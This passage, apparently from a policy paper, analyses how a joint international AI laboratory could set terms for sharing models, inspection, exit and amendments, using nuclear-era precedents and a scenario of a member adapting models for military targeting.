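| Laboratory's lag behind the frontier | Loss if open models lag by 4 months | Loss if open models lag by 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| 6 months | None | 3 months |

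A European laboratory might well fall in the lower rows. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that five American companies were expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, and argues that no coalition of middle powers can come close to spending that much. The laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would spend about 2 per cent of that amount a year. They reply that money does not decide everything, and cite the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively few resources.

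The laboratory in Forethought's plan would be in a stronger position, because its members would stop most frontier training elsewhere. But it could not prevent Chinese companies outside the project from releasing open models. *How far behind are open models* finds almost the same recent lag for Chinese open models as for open models overall.

These estimates would change if open releases stopped. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for an end to them once open models approach dangerous capabilities. If releases ended, a copy that a member had already received would stay valuable for longer, and a member would lose more if it were cut off.

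### A member that leaves after 18 months

Suppose a government joins on the day the laboratory releases its first model. The laboratory releases another every six months. After 18 months the government leaves to build a military system that finds targets in drone footage and plans attacks on them. The government owns 20,000 AI chips.

| | (a) Delivered weights and a peaceful-use promise | (b) Hosted access | (c) Hosted access and inspection of all large computing sites |
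|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's models | Keeps working copies of four | Loses them at cutoff | Loses them at cutoff |
| Versions adapted to its own needs | Keeps them | Loses them | Loses them |
| Trained staff and saved answers | Keeps them | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| Its own chips | Keeps them, uninspected | Keeps them, uninspected | Keeps them; others know where they are |
| Warning for other members | Possibly none | Records of what it asked the model | The same records, plus reports of large training runs |

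Under (a), the government would not need to leave to begin the military work. It could start on the first day, keep receiving new models, and announce its exit only after the fourth. The other members would have the kind of promise that Canada had at CIRUS, and no right to inspect.

The government would have to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on specialised data, but this takes little computing. As a rule of thumb, training needs six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token, a fragment of text or image. For a model with 100 billion weights and 10 billion tokens of military data:

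6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ operations.

A chip such as Nvidia's H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the job takes about 174 chip-days, or a little over four hours on 1,000 chips. Collecting the footage and testing the system would take far longer.

Under (b), the government loses the model and everything the laboratory adapted for it. It still has engineers with 18 months' experience and any answers it saved, which it could use to train another model (distillation). It would then adapt an open model, which on the figures above would set it back by zero to nine months, plus the time needed to repeat the tests. Hosting is still clearly better than (a), because the government has to start again without the laboratory's models, and the laboratory may have noticed suspicious requests before the government left.

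Inspection under (c) mainly hinders a government that wants to train its own frontier model. The draft treaty in Forethought's plan requires the laboratory's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would take about 29 million chip-days, or four years on the government's 20,000 chips. Even with 100,000 chips, about as many as the EU plans for each of its "AI gigafactories", it would take nearly ten months, long enough for inspectors to notice. The government could hide the work by spreading it over smaller sites, but training would take longer. Belfield cites an experiment with a small model in which training across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

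The fine-tuning job needs only about 1/170,000 of that computing, so inspectors at large sites would probably miss it. CIRUS likewise needed too little uranium for a fuel embargo to stop it. If an adapted open model is good enough for the military system, (c) adds little to (b).

### Terms to settle in advance

The founders could write six kinds of clause before they shared anything. Some already appear in published proposals, at least in outline. The others are inferences from the nuclear record that nobody has tested on an AI laboratory.

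| Clause | Origin | Nuclear precedent | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of prohibited uses, with arbitrators | Inferred; Forethought gives only a general aim | Dispute over "peaceful purposes"; arbitration between Canada and Euratom | Usage records and binding rulings |
| Control of members' own programmes | Published: Hausenloy and colleagues, Belfield, Forethought | Full-scope safeguards | Inspectors and chip supply |
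| Staged access | Published: Petropoulos and colleagues; delayed delivery is inferred | Sealed centrifuges; return of used fuel | Possession of the weights |
| Duties that survive exit | Inferred | Inspections at Rajasthan after Canada left | Inspectors and withheld money |
| Automatic consequences | Preset triggers published by Petropoulos and colleagues; automatic cutoff is inferred | US law of 1978 and its waivers | Control of hosting |
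| Amendments that bind members | Published: Forethought; the transition period is inferred | Tarapur sales contract | Access to later models |

### Prohibited uses

A ban on "military use" would probably lead to the same kind of argument as "peaceful purposes" did. Armies use AI to translate documents, schedule repairs and protect their networks. The partnership Abecassis and colleagues propose is also meant to strengthen members' armed forces. Forethought would give the laboratory the aim of "preventing destructive or destabilising applications", which each government could interpret in its own favour.

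The founders could instead list observable acts, such as using the model to select targets, training it on weapons data, removing its safety features or passing it to another country. Belfield takes this approach when he proposes monitoring licence holders for unauthorised copying and for fine-tuning that makes a model dangerous. Three arbitrators could settle disputes within 30 days, and the stricter reading would apply until they ruled. If the laboratory hosted the model, the arbitrators could check its records of the member's requests to the model, but if it had delivered the weights, they would have little beyond the member's own account.

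The main objection is that founders cannot foresee every route to a military system. A government could split a forbidden task into innocent-looking requests, such as identifying vehicles in one and measuring distances in another. The founders could let the arbitrators add acts with the same effect to the list, but few governments would welcome outsiders deciding what their armies may do. The usage records are also sensitive. Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries that depend on foreign AI risk having their data copied, and a joint laboratory that stored every ministry's requests would create a similar risk. The founders could let only the arbitrators' staff read the records, and only after a specific complaint.

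### Members' own programmes

The draft treaty's rule on training runs above 10²⁷ operations is the closest equivalent to full-scope safeguards. Forethought would require members to seek approval for these runs and accept oversight, so that the laboratory can check that the new model could not automate much of AI research.

Belfield offers a way to enforce such rules by letting only countries that meet international safeguards import advanced chips. The pressure on a country that lost its supply would build slowly. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years, so the country would have to replace about a quarter of its chips each year from other sources or do without them.

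Governments with their own AI companies would have the most reason to object, as France objected to inspecting plants that had nothing to do with its exports. They might also ask whether the rule would bind the largest member. Forethought's draft requires two-thirds of the votes for enforcement, so the United States can block any action against itself as long as it has 52 per cent. In practice this would exempt it from enforcement, though less openly than the NPT exempts the nuclear-weapon states. The other founders' main protection would be the kill switches that Forethought wants in every data centre, which the leaders of all nine governments would have access to.

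### Staged access

Petropoulos and colleagues would tighten access as models become more capable, but this makes sense only if the laboratory recognises the danger before release. As Belfield points out, developers often learn what a system can do only after training or using it. The laboratory cannot take back a published model, so it would be safer to start with hosted access and loosen the terms later.

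The founders could agree to give members a model's weights only once open models had matched it. On current estimates, a member would wait four to ten months and receive a model not much more powerful than those it could already download. The copy would still be useful as a reserve that nobody could switch off. Forecasts of the lag vary too much to be used for setting the date, so independent testers could decide when open models had caught up.

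This would only partly satisfy Abecassis and colleagues, who argue that defence planning and critical infrastructure should not rely on a model if someone else can revoke access to it. A member with a reserve copy could keep its services running, but on an older model. Local data centres under the laboratory's control would reduce delays and keep more of the work inside the country, but the host government could seize them. The government might gain less from seizing a data centre than from seizing a sealed centrifuge, because the laboratory could erase the key to the encrypted weights, provided it did so before the government copied them from a running machine.

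Each additional site is also another target for thieves. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had yet reached the third of the research institute RAND's five security levels, the level needed to stop most criminal gangs and insiders.

### Duties after exit

The IAEA kept inspecting Rajasthan for decades after Canada withdrew, but mostly because India chose not to end the agreement. An AI laboratory could ask each founder to accept such duties before it received anything:

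- **Notice.** A member gives a year's notice, and receives no new models during that year.
- **Uses.** The list of prohibited uses continues to apply to everything it received and to anything it built with it.
- **Copies and keys.** It deletes any weights and returns its part of the encryption key. The others disable its access to the kill switches.
- **Inspection.** An independent agency continues to visit its large computing sites for five years.

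The rule on keys fills a gap in Forethought's plan. If four of the nine founders left with their parts of the weights, the remaining five would not have the six parts needed to use their own models. A single departing founder with access to the kill switches might also be able to shut down everyone else's data centres.

No inspector can prove that a government has deleted every copy of a model, so the laboratory would need to hold back something a departing member wanted. For example, if a member had paid 5 per cent of a €35 billion budget, the laboratory could return that €1.75 billion in five annual payments of €350 million, each conditional on a clean inspection report. This might persuade a government to comply if it had left because of a dispute about money or policy, but a government that believed it needed the weapon would give up the payments.

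The founders could also restrict when members can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with treaties to restrict AI, not joint laboratories, recommends a fixed term during which a state could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances. The NPT has a similar condition but lets each state judge whether it applies, and North Korea used it to announce its withdrawal in 2003. The laboratory's founders could give that decision to the arbitrators, although a determined government might ignore them. Strict limits would also discourage governments from joining. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the original CERN asks its members to finance it for at least seven years and then lets them leave.

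### Automatic consequences

The US government took 604 days to bring one application for Tarapur fuel to the president. A laboratory that released a model every six months would release three in that time. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a plan with preset triggers, but the triggers would mainly change the laboratory's own oversight as AI became more capable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends detailed response plans for emergencies, including the theft of model weights, but someone would still have to decide whether to penalise a member.

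The founders could agree that a member would automatically lose access to new models and the ability to fine-tune existing ones 72 hours after inspectors reported a serious breach by that member, unless two-thirds of the other members voted to restore them. A single government could not block the penalty, as it could under the nuclear suppliers' consensus rule.

Inspectors can be wrong, and an automatic cutoff could harm people who depend on hosted services. The cutoff should therefore apply only to a few clear violations, such as refusing entry to inspectors, making an unlicensed copy or starting a large training run without approval. Hospitals and other essential services could keep using the existing model for a fixed 90 days, whereas the nuclear suppliers' exception for reactor safety had no time limit.

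Some breaches will still not match any trigger, and the members would have to vote on those, which they may find hard. Abecassis and colleagues argue that governments with different interests will find it harder to withhold a joint laboratory's technology altogether. They present this as an advantage for countries that want access, but it would also make the laboratory slower to punish a breach.

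### Changing the terms later

In the Tarapur dispute, the best American argument was that India had agreed in its sales contract to follow later changes in US law. Forethought's draft treaty for a joint AI laboratory would also allow its terms to change later, since two-thirds of the votes could amend any part of it. In its summary of the plan, Forethought also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty leaves out this requirement.

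This omission could give the United States complete control. Companies may buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but cannot vote. If they bought them all, and the laboratory counted only shares that carry votes, the American share would be at least:

52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 67.5 per cent.

The United States could then change the terms alone, so the founders should put the second requirement in the treaty itself. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest a similar double majority, with separate votes among all full members and among the founders.

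A clause that binds members to future amendments may deter more governments than any other, because they cannot know what they are agreeing to. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes the opposite approach in an organisation that China has proposed, which accepts few shared values in return for the widest possible membership. Countries outside the laboratory can also download open models. If these are only four months behind the laboratory's, a government gives up fairly little by refusing strict terms, as Argentina did when it bought West German reactors to avoid Canada's conditions. A laboratory with a small lead may therefore have to choose between strict terms and many members.

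The laboratory could make amendments easier to accept by applying them to new models at once and to existing hosted models after a year. Congress had trouble imposing new terms on Tarapur partly because India had a promise of fuel for reactors that would run for decades. AI models become outdated much sooner, so a member that rejected the new terms would keep the old terms only for models it would soon want to replace.
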